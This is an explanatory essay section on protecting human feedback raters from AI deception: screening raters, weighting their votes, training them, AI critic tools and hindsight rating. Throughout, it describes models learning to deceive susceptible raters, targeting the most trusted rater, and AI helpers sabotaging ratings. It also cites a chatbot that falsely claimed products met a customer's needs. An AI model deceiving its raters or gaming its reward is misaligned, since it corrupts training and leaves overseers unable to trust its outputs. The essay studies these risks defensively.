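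Raters can also learn to give the answers researchers want. *BeaverTails* (2023), a collection of human judgments on the safety of chatbot answers, required candidate raters to score at least 90% on a test based on the researchers' answers. Over two months of the project, agreement between the raters and the researchers rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Their main disagreements had included how an AI assistant should approach subjects such as marijuana legalisation and gun control. Better agreement on such questions may only mean that the raters had adopted the researchers' views.

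### Two screens compared

How much a screen helps depends on how strongly its measure is related to susceptibility. If scores are bell-shaped, dropping the lowest fifth of people on any measure raises the average score of those who remain by 0.35 standard deviations. Their average resistance to deception then improves by

gain = 0.35 × r,

where r is the correlation between the measure and resistance to deception.

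Suppose one developer screens on a personal trait that explains 3% of the variation in susceptibility (a correlation of 0.17), about as much as self-rated cognitive decline explained in the first survey by Yang and colleagues. Another developer uses a work-sample test, in which candidates do a short piece of the job, judging deceptive and honest answers. Suppose its results have a correlation of 0.6 with resistance to deception. The table assumes that candidates' false positive rates average 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

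| | Trait explaining 3% | Work-sample test |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with resistance to deception | 0.17 | 0.6 |
| Gain from dropping the lowest fifth | 0.06 standard deviations | 0.21 standard deviations |
| Average false positive rate afterwards | 29.4% | 27.9% |
| Share of those dropped who belong to the most susceptible fifth | 27% | 50% |

If the developer dropped a fifth of the candidates at random, 20% of those dropped would belong to the most susceptible fifth. Screening on the trait raises that share only to 27%, so nearly three-quarters of the people it excludes are not in that fifth.

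The work-sample test lowers the false positive rate three and a half times as much, but still by only about two points. A developer who can be more selective will gain more. Keeping only the top fifth of candidates on the work-sample test would bring the rate down to 21.6%. Keeping only the top fifth on the trait would bring it down to 27.6%, barely lower than the rate from dropping just the bottom fifth on the work-sample test.

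A correlation of 0.6 is an assumption, but a short test could reach it. With the spread of ability assumed above, if a candidate judges 12 wrong answers, the share she accepts would correlate at about 0.61 with her true false positive rate on answers of that kind. With 50 wrong answers, the correlation would be about 0.85. The correlation with her false positive rate on the job will be lower if the model deceives raters in ways the test leaves out.

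### Age, schooling and the law

Age would be a much worse screen than the trait in the table. In the large consumer survey described earlier, age explained 0.2% of the variation in who lost money after encountering fraud. Dropping the fifth of candidates with the riskiest ages would improve the pool by about 0.016 standard deviations, which would lower the false positive rate by less than a fifth of a percentage point. Screening by age could even make the pool worse, since the oldest people in Fan and colleagues' experiment were the best at telling right AI answers from wrong ones. If schooling helps people judge certain kinds of answers, a developer can test that judgment directly instead of screening by schooling.

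The law gives developers another reason to avoid such screens. US federal law protects employees and job applicants aged 40 or over from age discrimination, and European Union countries must prohibit age discrimination in employment. Schooling requirements can also be unlawful. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose high-school diploma requirement excluded many more Black than white workers and had no demonstrated connection with the job. A test of memory or cognitive decline may conflict with disability law. Many raters are contractors, and US employment law mainly protects employees, so a rater's rights may depend on how a court would classify her. A work-sample test can also exclude one group more than another, but an employer can defend it by showing that it measures the work.

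Jury selection is a useful parallel because American lawyers have long tried to predict how people will decide. The Supreme Court barred prosecutors from excluding jurors by race in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), and later rulings extended the principle to other lawyers and to exclusion by sex. Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, suggest that knowing jurors' race and sex may add little to such predictions. They recruited 410 people as mock jurors in a wrongful-dismissal case and asked beforehand about their backgrounds and their attitudes to subjects such as workplace discrimination. A statistical model that used attitudes correctly predicted 81.8% of the verdicts in a test group of 137 jurors. Adding demographic attributes such as race and gender did not change this figure. Three professional jury consultants, voting by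 majority, correctly predicted 69.3%.

The study predicted which side people would take, not whether they would be misled. Still, questions closely related to the decision were far more informative than demographic categories, which is another reason to prefer the work-sample test.

### Weighting votes by error rate

A developer who doesn't want to exclude anyone can give more reliable raters more influence. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best weights in 1982, for questions with two equally likely answers and raters whose errors are independent. As Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, explain, a rater who errs with probability e should have the weight

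w = log((1 − e)/e).

The ratio inside the brackets is the odds that the rater is right. A rater who errs 10% of the time is right nine times for every time she is wrong, so her vote multiplies the odds of the answer she picks by nine. A second independent vote multiplies the odds again. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the developer can add the weights on each side and choose the answer with the larger total. A rater who errs half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who errs more often gets a negative weight, because her vote is evidence for the other answer.

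Suppose one rater errs 10% of the time and two others err 30% of the time. Using natural logarithms, the first has a weight of 2.20 and the others have 0.85 each. The two weaker raters together have only 1.69, so the best rater wins every disagreement and the panel errs 10% of the time, exactly as she does. With equal votes, the panel is wrong whenever at least two raters are wrong:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) + 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 13.2%.

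Weighting is therefore better by about three percentage points if the developer knows the error rates. In practice the developer has to estimate them, and a short test can give a lucky rater far too much influence. A rater who gets every test item right has an estimated error rate of zero, which makes her weight infinite, so she would outvote any number of colleagues with imperfect scores. A rater who errs 30% of the time has about a 3% chance of getting ten out of ten. Among 20 such raters, the chance that at least one does is about 44%.

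Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight for small samples, which is the share of test items a rater got right minus one half. It can't exceed 0.5, so no single rater can dominate a large panel, but the panel also makes less use of an outstanding rater. They also give a Bayesian solution, which combines each rater's score with a prior expectation about how good raters are, so that a perfect score on ten items isn't treated as proof that the rater is always right.

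### A trusting rater's rejections

A single error rate doesn't show that an easily deceived rater's rejections can be informative. The trusting rater in the invented example near the start accepted 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Her acceptance means little, because she accepts right answers only about 1.6 times as often as wrong ones. But she rejects 40% of wrong answers and just 5% of right ones, so when she rejects an answer, the odds that it is wrong become eight times higher. The suspicious rater's rejections mean little, but when he accepts an answer, the odds that it is right become eight times higher.

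A developer who weighted each rater's approvals and rejections separately could use the best evidence from both the trusting rater and the suspicious one. Screening out the trusting rater would discard her rejections, which are as informative as the suspicious rater's approvals. Her rejections would no longer be as informative if a model learned to write wrong answers that she never rejects.

### Estimating error rates without known answers

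On many of the tasks for which developers need raters, nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced the same difficulty with medical records, where different observers can record different things about a patient and nobody has the true response. Their method estimates each observer's error rates from the pattern of agreement. In a simple version, it works like this:

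1. Assume a provisional answer to every question, such as the majority's.
2. Estimate each rater's error rate by comparing her verdicts with the provisional answers.
3. Recalculate how likely each answer is to be right, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the figures stop changing.

The method uses the same formula as optimal weighting with known answers, according to *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026). But a developer with known answers can count each rater's mistakes instead of inferring them.

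It may seem impossible to learn who is right from votes alone, but independent errors leave a trace. If two raters with error rates e₁ and e₂ agree on a share a of yes-or-no questions, then

2a − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

The best rater in the example above would agree with each of the others 66% of the time, and they would agree with each other 58% of the time. The left-hand side is therefore 0.32 for the two pairs that include her and 0.16 for the remaining pair. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives

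(1 − 2e₁)² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64,

so 1 − 2e₁ is 0.8 and e₁ is 10%. The developer has recovered her error rate without knowing the answer to any question.

But the square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would mean that she errs 90% of the time and that every answer is the opposite of what it seemed. The votes fit both possibilities equally well. In *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, Gao and Zhou (2013) choose between them by assuming that raters are right more than half the time on average. With that assumption, the method can do well even when most raters guess at random, and they show that majority voting can fail in that situation.

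It also copes with some sabotage. *STABLEVAL* (2026) reports simulations in which up to 40% of annotators were adversarial. Majority voting became much less accurate, while Dawid and Skene's method had the lowest error. In the simulations of *Confident in the Crowd* (2021), a related maximum-likelihood method kept its accuracy until about 35% of the workers were saboteurs. A simpler weighted vote did worse than an unweighted one once saboteurs reached about 30%.

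### When raters share an error

A saboteur who answers every question wrongly is fairly easy to recognise, but deceived raters are harder to identify because they answer most questions correctly and make the same mistakes on the rest.

Suppose Ana and a colleague, Carl, both trust official-sounding answers. They are wrong about the same 30% of questions and right about the rest, while Ben is always right. Ana and Carl agree 100% of the time, and each agrees with Ben 70% of the time. By the formula above, Ana and Carl never err and Ben errs 30% of the time, which is the reverse of the truth.

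A majority vote would also follow Ana and Carl, but Dawid and Skene's method can do worse than a majority vote when the raters who share an error are a minority. If Ben is replaced by three raters who each err independently on 20% of questions, a majority of the five is wrong about 15% of the time, because the new raters often outvote Ana and Carl. Dawid and Skene's method treats Ana and Carl's constant agreement as evidence that they are right, so it adopts their answers and is wrong 30% of the time. Gao and Zhou make the general point that majority voting is more robust when the method's assumptions are false.

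In Kohli's tests of nine AI judges with correlated errors, the method scored 70.7% on the main dataset, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority. On another dataset it did slightly better than the majority (89.5% against 88.7%). Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires known answers, scored only 72.2% on the main dataset. Kohli also tried weights designed to cancel correlated errors, which helped on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another.

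Some newer methods try to model what raters have in common. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes a filter that discounts agreement among judges whose errors are correlated. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) assume that AI judges' scores reflect both true quality and shared influences, such as a bias toward long answers, and separate the two statistically. Their method reduced errors by up to 26.8% on public benchmarks.

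The calculation can find several influences that the judges share, but it can't by itself identify which one is quality. Zhao and colleagues normally assume that quality is the strongest. If most raters respond more to a confident tone than to accuracy, the calculation would then treat tone as quality. Where the assumption may fail, they suggest checking against a small set of items that people have rated. With human raters who may be deceived, those items would need independently verified answers, so the developer would still have to build known-answer tests.

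### Reliability weights in feedback training

Researchers have begun to use such estimates in feedback training. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied a version of Dawid and Skene's method to 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, who could prefer either answer or call a tie. The annotators' estimated reliability averaged 0.65, and most scored between 0.5 and 0.8. A few scored below 0.4, but mainly because they had rated too few items for a stable estimate. A developer who dismissed the lowest scorers would have had too little data on many of them to know whether they were unreliable.

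The method also treated more verdicts as uncertain, classing 29% of the comparisons as ties, up from 12% under a simple combination of votes. These ties were left out of training. A Llama model trained on the remaining comparisons, with more weight on those where reliable annotators agreed, won 46.6% of its contests on a benchmark of difficult questions. The same model won 43.7% after standard training.

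*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used the same 227 annotators. Its method gives more weight to a verdict if the annotator has been reliable and if the model being trained also rates the chosen answer higher. In an AI-judged comparison that corrects for answer length, the method raised a Llama model's win rate from 36.7% to 41.1%.

This arrangement is risky when the model may be learning to deceive. Suppose the method considers a rater 90% reliable, and she rejects a misleading answer that the model gives a 95% chance of being the better one. The probability that her verdict is correct comes out as

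(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32%.

Training would then push the model mostly towards the misleading answer, even though a reliable rater had recognised it as misleading. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could cause their method to treat wrong labels as reliable. They didn't see this happen with the well-behaved models they used, and their reliability estimates stayed accurate when they added artificial noise to the data. But adding this noise does not test what happens when the model's own persuasive answers cause the errors.

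Neither experiment shows that weighting makes a model less deceptive. The benchmarks measure how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers, and it might prefer a persuasive wrong answer too. In both experiments, reliability means agreement with an inferred right answer, so a rater who is often alone in noticing a deception will look unreliable.

Another proposal, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), is to give less weight to annotators who contradict themselves, for example when they see the same question later or in different words. This should reduce the influence of careless raters, but not Ana's if she picks the official-sounding answer every time.

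### The favoured rater as a target

Weights that are right when a developer sets them can become wrong during training. In the three-rater example, the weighted panel always follows its best rater, so a wrong answer only has to deceive her to be accepted. Suppose the model learns to produce answers that deceive her 40% of the time and the others no more often than before. The weighted panel would then err 40% of the time, compared with 25.8% under equal votes.

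| Wrong verdicts on the panel | Log-odds weights | Equal votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers (raters err 10%, 30% and 30%) | 10% | 13.2% |
| Answers that deceive the favoured rater 40% of the time | 40% | 25.8% |
| Answers that deceive each of the other two 60% of the time | 10% | 40.8% |

Weighting can also protect a panel, as the last row shows. If the weaker raters share a weakness that the best one lacks, the weighted panel is not deceived, while the equally weighted panel usually is. Weighting is safer if training is more likely to find tricks that work on several weak raters than one that works on the strongest. This is hard to know beforehand, because a rater's past accuracy measures how well she judged the answers she has seen, not how well she will judge the ones that training finds.

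A modest new weakness in the favoured rater is enough to make the original weights less accurate than equal votes, even if her error rate stays well below 40%. If she errs with probability x and the others still err 30% of the time, equal votes err with probability 0.09 + 0.42x, which is lower than x once x passes about 15.5%.

A larger panel reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With four weaker raters instead of two, the original weights produce errors 8.3% of the time on ordinary answers, compared with 11.0% for equal votes. When the favoured rater is deceived 40% of the time, the error rate is 30.9% with the original weights and 19.0% with equal votes.

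If the developer learned that the favoured rater now errs 40% of the time, it could update the weights. The log-odds formula would cut her weight to 0.41, and the panel would do as well as it would with equal votes. The developer could detect the change with new test items, but only if they contained the model's latest tricks. It could also use estimates based on agreement, provided the other raters weren't falling for the same answers. Until the update, every wrong answer she accepts rewards the trick that deceived her. A developer can limit the damage by capping how much any one person's vote counts, though this loses some accuracy on ordinary answers.

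### Weighting by stated confidence

Raters could also report how sure they are, and the developer could use this to weight their verdicts. UK AISI lists two ways of doing this as open research questions. The developer could give less weight to a rater's less confident choices, or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

Weighting raters by their confidence can fail because a persuasive adviser can make people more confident without making them more accurate, as consultancy did in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. For example, two raters might correctly reject an answer but be only 60% sure, while a third, whom the answer has deceived, is 95% sure that it is right. If the developer converts confidence into log-odds weights, the two correct raters get 0.41 each and the deceived rater gets 2.94. She outvotes them, although a simple majority would have been correct.

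Huang and colleagues tested a mild form of confidence weighting by removing the comparisons annotators were least sure about. The trained model's win rate on difficult questions rose from 43.7% to 45.2%, but on a second benchmark its raw win rate fell slightly, from 39.5% to 38.7%. Their reliability estimates did better on both benchmarks.

A rater's stated confidence is more useful if the developer first checks how often she is right at each level of confidence. Known-answer items can show how often she is right when she says she is 90% sure, and the developer can use that figure instead of hers. Here too, the developer should check deceptive items separately. When she says she is 90% sure, a rater might be right 90% of the time on ordinary answers but only half the time on persuasive ones, which would make her stated confidence useless on the answers where the developer most needs it.

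### Weighting by topic

Giving each rater a single weight assumes that the rater is about equally reliable on every subject. Suppose Ana errs on 5% of tax questions and 40% of chemistry questions, and Ben does the reverse. On an even mix of the two, both err 22.5% of the time, so they get equal weight. If a coin toss settles their disagreements, their joint error rate is also 22.5%. With separate weights for each subject, Ana decides the tax questions and Ben the chemistry questions, and the error rate falls to 5%.

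Jury learning, an earlier method that Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, also varies whose judgment counts, but it was meant for disputes in which people reasonably disagree, such as what counts as toxic. A model learns to predict how each annotator would label an item. The developer then specifies a jury, for instance one in which half the members belong to the group that a comment insults, and the system returns the verdict it predicts for that jury. When practitioners tried this, the juries they chose changed 14% of the classifications. For questions with right answers, the developer can choose jurors by their accuracy on similar questions.

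Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, selected and weighted AI judges by their predicted reliability. For each of ten judges, they trained a model to predict whether the judge would agree with human experts, using features such as an answer's length, complexity and subject. For every item, the system assembled a new jury from the judges it expected to be most reliable and weighted them by those predictions. The researchers measured agreement with the experts by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. In checking whether answers were supported by their sources, the system scored 0.68, compared with 0.65 for the best fixed weights, 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for a plain average of all ten. Ignoring ties, this means the system put about 84% of pairs of answers in the same order as the experts, compared with 79%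 for the plain average.

The best judge differed from task to task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest at checking whether summaries were faithful to their sources and one of the weakest at checking whether they were complete. The juries became less accurate on longer and more complex answers, and the system's estimates of each judge's reliability transferred only partly to subjects it had not been trained on. Li and colleagues used human experts' scores to learn when each judge was reliable, so a developer would have to trust those experts first.

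Nobody appears to have tested topic weights with human raters whom a model is being trained to persuade. Topic weights would need far more testing than personal weights, because if a dozen deceptive items give a rough estimate of one person's false positive rate, separate estimates for 20 subjects would take 240 items per person. Narrower topics also have fewer qualified raters, so the model may need to deceive only one person to get its wrong answers about chemistry accepted. A developer can avoid this by finding at least three good raters for every important subject, preferably people who learned it in different ways, and giving them equal votes on that subject.

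## Protecting raters from deception

Screening and weighting leave each rater as easy to deceive as before. A developer can also train raters, improve their working conditions or give them tools for checking answers. If raters are still deceived, the developer can change which verdicts reach the model and when people give them.

### Training people to spot deception

Employers have long trained staff to recognise phishing, but the largest controlled trials show little benefit. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month experiment with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. Each employee received about one fake phishing email a month. Those who clicked on the link saw a training page, except for a randomly chosen control group, who saw only an error message. The training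 was either plain text or a set of questions, and either general or about the email that had just fooled them.

Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Averaged over the ten fake emails, the rates were about 12.0% and 13.8%, a difference of one click for every 58 emails. The choice of email mattered far more, with 1.8% of recipients clicking on a message about an Outlook password and 30.8% on one about vacation policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who first clicked on the eighth email.

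Employees completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half ended within ten seconds. Those who finished an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who left one unfinished. This may be because careful people are more likely to finish, although people who finished the plain-text pages did no better afterwards. The mandatory annual security course made no detectable difference. People who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as people who were overdue for it.

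Most earlier studies found that phishing training helped, but they mostly used laboratory volunteers or workplace comparisons without random assignment. Randomised trials in workplaces were less encouraging. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues, with 14,000 employees, in which the trained group did worse than the untrained one. In a smaller trial by Lain's team, training helped slightly, but no more than emails that only warned of consequences for failing again. People may therefore benefit mainly from being reminded that phishing exists.

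A reminder can make raters more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a rater accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones before training, and 75% and 45% after it. She now accepts a quarter fewer wrong answers, but she also rejects more right ones, so on an even mix she makes as many mistakes as before. The San Diego experiment counted clicks on fake emails, so it can't show whether employees also began to ignore genuine ones.

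Trials that include honest material have had mixed results. DeLiema and colleagues reported in 2025 that people became more accurate after they practised labelling emails and websites as real or fraudulent, with immediate feedback. Written tips also worked at first, but only the practice still helped two to three weeks later. In a 2022 trial by Burke and colleagues, short videos or texts made people less interested in fraudulent investments, but after six months the effect remained only in people who had received a reminder. Neither programme lowered people's opinion of legitimate material, so both seem to have made people better at telling it from fraud. In Kenya, however, Kubilay and colleagues found in 2023 that tips about fraudulent text messages led people to flag genuine messages too.

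Other trials measured only responses to fraud. Scheibe and colleagues (2014) had volunteers phone vulnerable consumers with a warning, and later had a former telemarketer try a mock scam on those consumers. A warning about the same scam helped after two weeks but not after four, while a warning about a different scam still helped after four. Jensen and colleagues (2024) found that a message to 11,447 Danish bank customers had no effect on later fraud. Langton and colleagues (2025) found that letters to households that had already paid mail scammers slightly reduced their responses over the next four months.

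Misinformation researchers have argued over the same distinction. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed experiments with games that teach players how fake news manipulates them, and concluded in 2023 that the games made people more suspicious of all news without making them better at telling real news from fake. A 2025 meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues covered more experiments of this general kind and found that people did get better at telling the two apart, without becoming more suspicious overall.

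Raters may gain more from practice at their own task than from general warnings. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether sentences from Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. Individual verdicts were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% of the time in a later round with the same pool of people. This gain is much larger than the one from phishing training, but the study had no unpractised control group, and the less able raters may have dropped out.

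A developer who trains raters should therefore give them a mix of right answers and persuasive wrong ones, tell them immediately which were wrong, and repeat the exercise with answers from the latest model. The effect of a single course at hiring would probably wear off. In the studies that Ho and colleagues review, people's scores on security quizzes returned to their original level within four or five months, and in one case within a month.

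### Time, pauses, pay and a second opinion

Extra time did little to help the 106 freelancers in the second study by Recchia and colleagues, although people misjudge more emails when they are hurried. The freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each question online after seeing GPT-4's answer. They were right 73–74% of the time, and would have scored 75% by always agreeing with GPT-4. Ten other people did the research without seeing an AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 freelancers, and two scored lower than nearly all of them.

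Giving raters more time per answer also means collecting fewer verdicts. UK AISI lists as an open question whether extra time for reflection still helps after accounting for the reduction in training data. Suppose a developer can pay for either three quick verdicts on an answer or one slow one. If quick raters each err 30% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote of three errs 21.6% of the time, so the slow rater has to err less often than that to be the better choice. If the quick raters all make the same mistakes, the majority still errs 30% of the time, and even a small improvement from slowing down is worthwhile.

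Some experiments have also tested paying for accuracy. Recchia and colleagues paid their first 67 freelancers $17.50 per question. They gave the other 39 a further $15 for each right answer and let them stop early or continue past 20 minutes. Among people who saw only GPT-4's answer, accuracy was 74% under both schemes. Few people took the extra time, and even those who could earn the bonus grew more confident in wrong answers as they researched. Wen and colleagues also paid their evaluators more for correct verdicts, but most still judged the trained model's outputs less accurately. Bonuses can discourage careless work but can't help someone who is already trying and sees no flaw. None of these experiments compared hourly pay with pay per item, so the benefit of removing the reward for speed is still a guess based on the research on hurry.

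Another idea, borrowed from fraud prevention, is a forced pause. Singapore's police can hold a suspected victim's bank transactions while they investigate. In 2022, researchers who had interviewed fraud victims found that warnings worked best when they appeared on the payment approval screen and referred to the specific payment. A rater could similarly see a prompt such as "This answer cites no source for its main claim" just before she submits her verdict.

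A related idea is to have people make their own decision before they see an AI system's advice. Jain and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which people who did this relied less on the system's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues also asked for a first guess, but people still moved strongly towards the model's answer. In their first study, the average probability that participants gave that answer rose from 53% to 81%. Those participants had been right only about 56% of the time on their own, so they had little knowledge to rely on. Committing to an answer first may help mainly when the rater knows something about the subject.

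The evidence for consulting a second person is weak. Discussion barely changed accuracy in the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, and fraud victims who asked friends for financial advice did no better than those who didn't. UK AISI treats discussion before rating as another open question. A colleague might be more useful if the rater shared the question but not the chatbot's answer. The colleague could still be wrong, but the answer would not have persuaded them.

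Monotony is a further problem. UK AISI notes that a person who audits an AI system may see work that is almost all fine, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare failure. Airport screening systems address the same problem by inserting images of fake weapons to keep staff attentive. Developers could similarly insert answers they know are wrong, which they need anyway for testing raters.

### AI critics and assistants

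A tool that points out flaws could help a rater who would never find them alone. In 2024, OpenAI reported an early success with CriticGPT, a model it had trained to find errors in ChatGPT's code. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. It also reported some false ones, and critics that listed more real bugs tended to list more false ones too. People who worked with CriticGPT reported fewer false bugs than it did alone. But as Jain and colleagues point out, people working with the critic did not outperform the critic alone.

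Jain and colleagues then tested which parts of an AI assistant's output help a rater. Their assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. On its own, it judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, but only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where it was least confident. The majority vote of unaided raters was correct on 71.3% of those 280. The researchers showed different parts of the output to separate groups of raters, and the table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences.

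| What raters saw | When the assistant's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no assistance |
| Two full cases for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Raters who saw the assistant's full output accepted its mistakes. Those who saw two opposing arguments did about as well as people with no help, so they may have ignored the arguments. These are the two known failures of AI assistance. Quotations were the only format that helped when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, probably because raters had to draw their own conclusions from them.

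In the most accurate arrangement, the AI system decided the sentences on which its confidence was high, and a majority of raters with quotations decided the rest. Accuracy over all the sentences was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help and 87.7% for the AI system alone. In the later round, when unaided raters had improved, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the assistant's full output with its confidence made raters less accurate.

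Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found less benefit on a wider range of problems. More than 420 people answered questions from nine collections, including three on detecting deception. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, people without help were right 28.4% of the time, and people who saw the model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, were right 38.3% of the time. The model alone scored 37.7%.

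Accuracy improved mainly on questions that the model had answered correctly, where it rose by 17.4 points. On questions the model had answered incorrectly, it rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance. People tended to favor the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right, which Xu and colleagues call overreliance. But the help did not make people measurably worse on the questions the model got wrong, so the evidence of harm is weaker than in the experiment with Gemini's sentences.

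They also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and giving people the parts on which the model had low confidence. This helped on some reading and search tasks but not on detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the model produced questions about gardening and none about whether the AI system in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. The model's confidence also didn't help in choosing which deception questions to give to people, because it was no higher when the model was right than when it was wrong. A developer who sends raters only the answers on which an AI checker has low confidence could therefore miss the deceptive ones.

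### When the helper deceives too

An AI helper may also mislead raters. It has probably been trained similarly to the model it checks, and Jain and colleagues themselves warn that future systems might deliberately sabotage ratings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, describes a milder version of the problem, in which raters "spoon-fed" the answer by a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, leaving little point in having raters.

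Questioning the helper is not a dependable defence. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, people reached the right answer in 72 conversations where the model had originally chosen the wrong one. In 40 of these, they caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. But the researchers expect that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that deceives competently.

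A helper's average usefulness can also hide the harm it does. Suppose its explanations raise raters' accuracy by 15 points when it is right and lower it by 20 points when it is wrong. If it is right 95% of the time, the average effect is

0.95 × 15 − 0.05 × 20 = +13.25 points.

If the helper is wrong on exactly the answers that the trained model has made deceptive, raters do 20 points worse on those answers, and training rewards deception more than it would without a helper. A developer can check for this by testing raters on deceptive answers with and without the helper.

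Limiting the helper to things that someone can check is safer. In the Gemini experiment, a program guaranteed that each quotation came from the cited web page, so the assistant could not invent evidence. It could still choose quotations selectively, as the misleading model in Wen and colleagues' reading task did. A second helper with the opposite aim could supply what the first left out. This is the idea behind debate, but the judge then has to weigh the two. Developers should also avoid rewarding a helper for persuading raters, because that would train it in the same way as the model it is supposed to expose.

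### Hiding who is rating

The remaining protections assume that some people will still be deceived. If a model can recognise those people, it can learn to deceive only them, so a developer might remove the information that identifies them, most usefully from the reward model's input.

In the earlier example, susceptible people gave a deceptive answer a reward of 1 and an honest one 0.5, while everyone else gave 0 and 0.8. If 2% of people are susceptible and the reward model can't tell who they are, it learns the average rewards, 0.02 for deception and 0.794 for honesty. The chatbot may still detect that it is talking to a susceptible person, but deceiving her no longer earns it a higher reward. If most people are susceptible, hiding their identity doesn't remove the incentive to deceive, because deception has the higher average.

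This requires a single reward model that scores replies for everyone. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot was trained directly on each simulated user's own reaction, so a developer would have to hide the clues from the chatbot itself. Removing background notes and memories of earlier chats would eliminate the strongest clues, but the chatbot could still recognise susceptible users from how they respond to it.

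Hiding personal details prevents a chatbot from taking special care with a recovering gambler, for example, and prevents a reward model from rewarding such care. The subject of a conversation can also reveal that a user is vulnerable. Nearly everyone who asks how to hide gambling losses from a spouse has a gambling problem, and no editing can hide that without changing the question.

Someone else could rate those conversations. A person who is not lonely, in debt or flattered by the reply can judge it more calmly, and by the earlier calculation even a few reliable verdicts can outweigh many from deceived raters. The difficulty is privacy. UK AISI suggests developing tools that redact or paraphrase sensitive material so that human auditors can review an AI system's work without seeing that material, and the same tools might let a stranger rate a conversation about a failing marriage. The stranger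 would need enough of the story to see why a reply was harmful, and could still misjudge what the user wanted from the conversation.

### Rating after the consequences are known

A rater who judges advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the chatbot's own claims influence her prediction. The chatbot can therefore get a higher reward by making her too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose having raters judge advice after seeing the outcome. Since waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, they use simulated ones. Someone talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, a second model predicts what happens next, and the rater then gives a verdict.

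They tested this with shopping advice. The chatbot knew the features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. In one example, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three had. The chatbot claimed that two of them did after it was trained on immediate ratings, but told the truth after it was trained on hindsight ratings.

Two hundred people then tried the two kinds of chatbot. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs. The researchers also scored each decision. A purchase that failed the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

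| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they saw the outcome, people were about equally happy with both chatbots, so no method of pooling or weighting those first ratings could have clearly shown which one was misleading them. The ratings they gave after seeing the outcome did show this, and giving them required no expertise or resistance to persuasion.

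Another AI model supplied the ratings used in training and people only tested the result, which leaves an important gap in the evidence. Shopping also has unusually clear outcomes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over a long time or in several stages.

They argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to deceive. If the model that predicts the outcome isn't given what the chatbot told the customer, the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. But the prediction can contain the same mistake as the advice. If the simulation also assumes that boiling removes lead, it will predict safe water, and Ana will still approve the answer after seeing the prediction. Waiting for the real outcome might not help her either, since she can't taste lead and may never connect it with a later illness.

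### Which protection suits which weakness

The table matches these protections to four kinds of weakness: lasting ones, temporary ones such as tiredness, ones that most raters share, and ones that only a few have.

| Protection | Weakness it suits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with feedback | Lasting | Fades, and may only raise suspicion |
| More time and pauses | Passing | Little help to someone who can't find the flaw |
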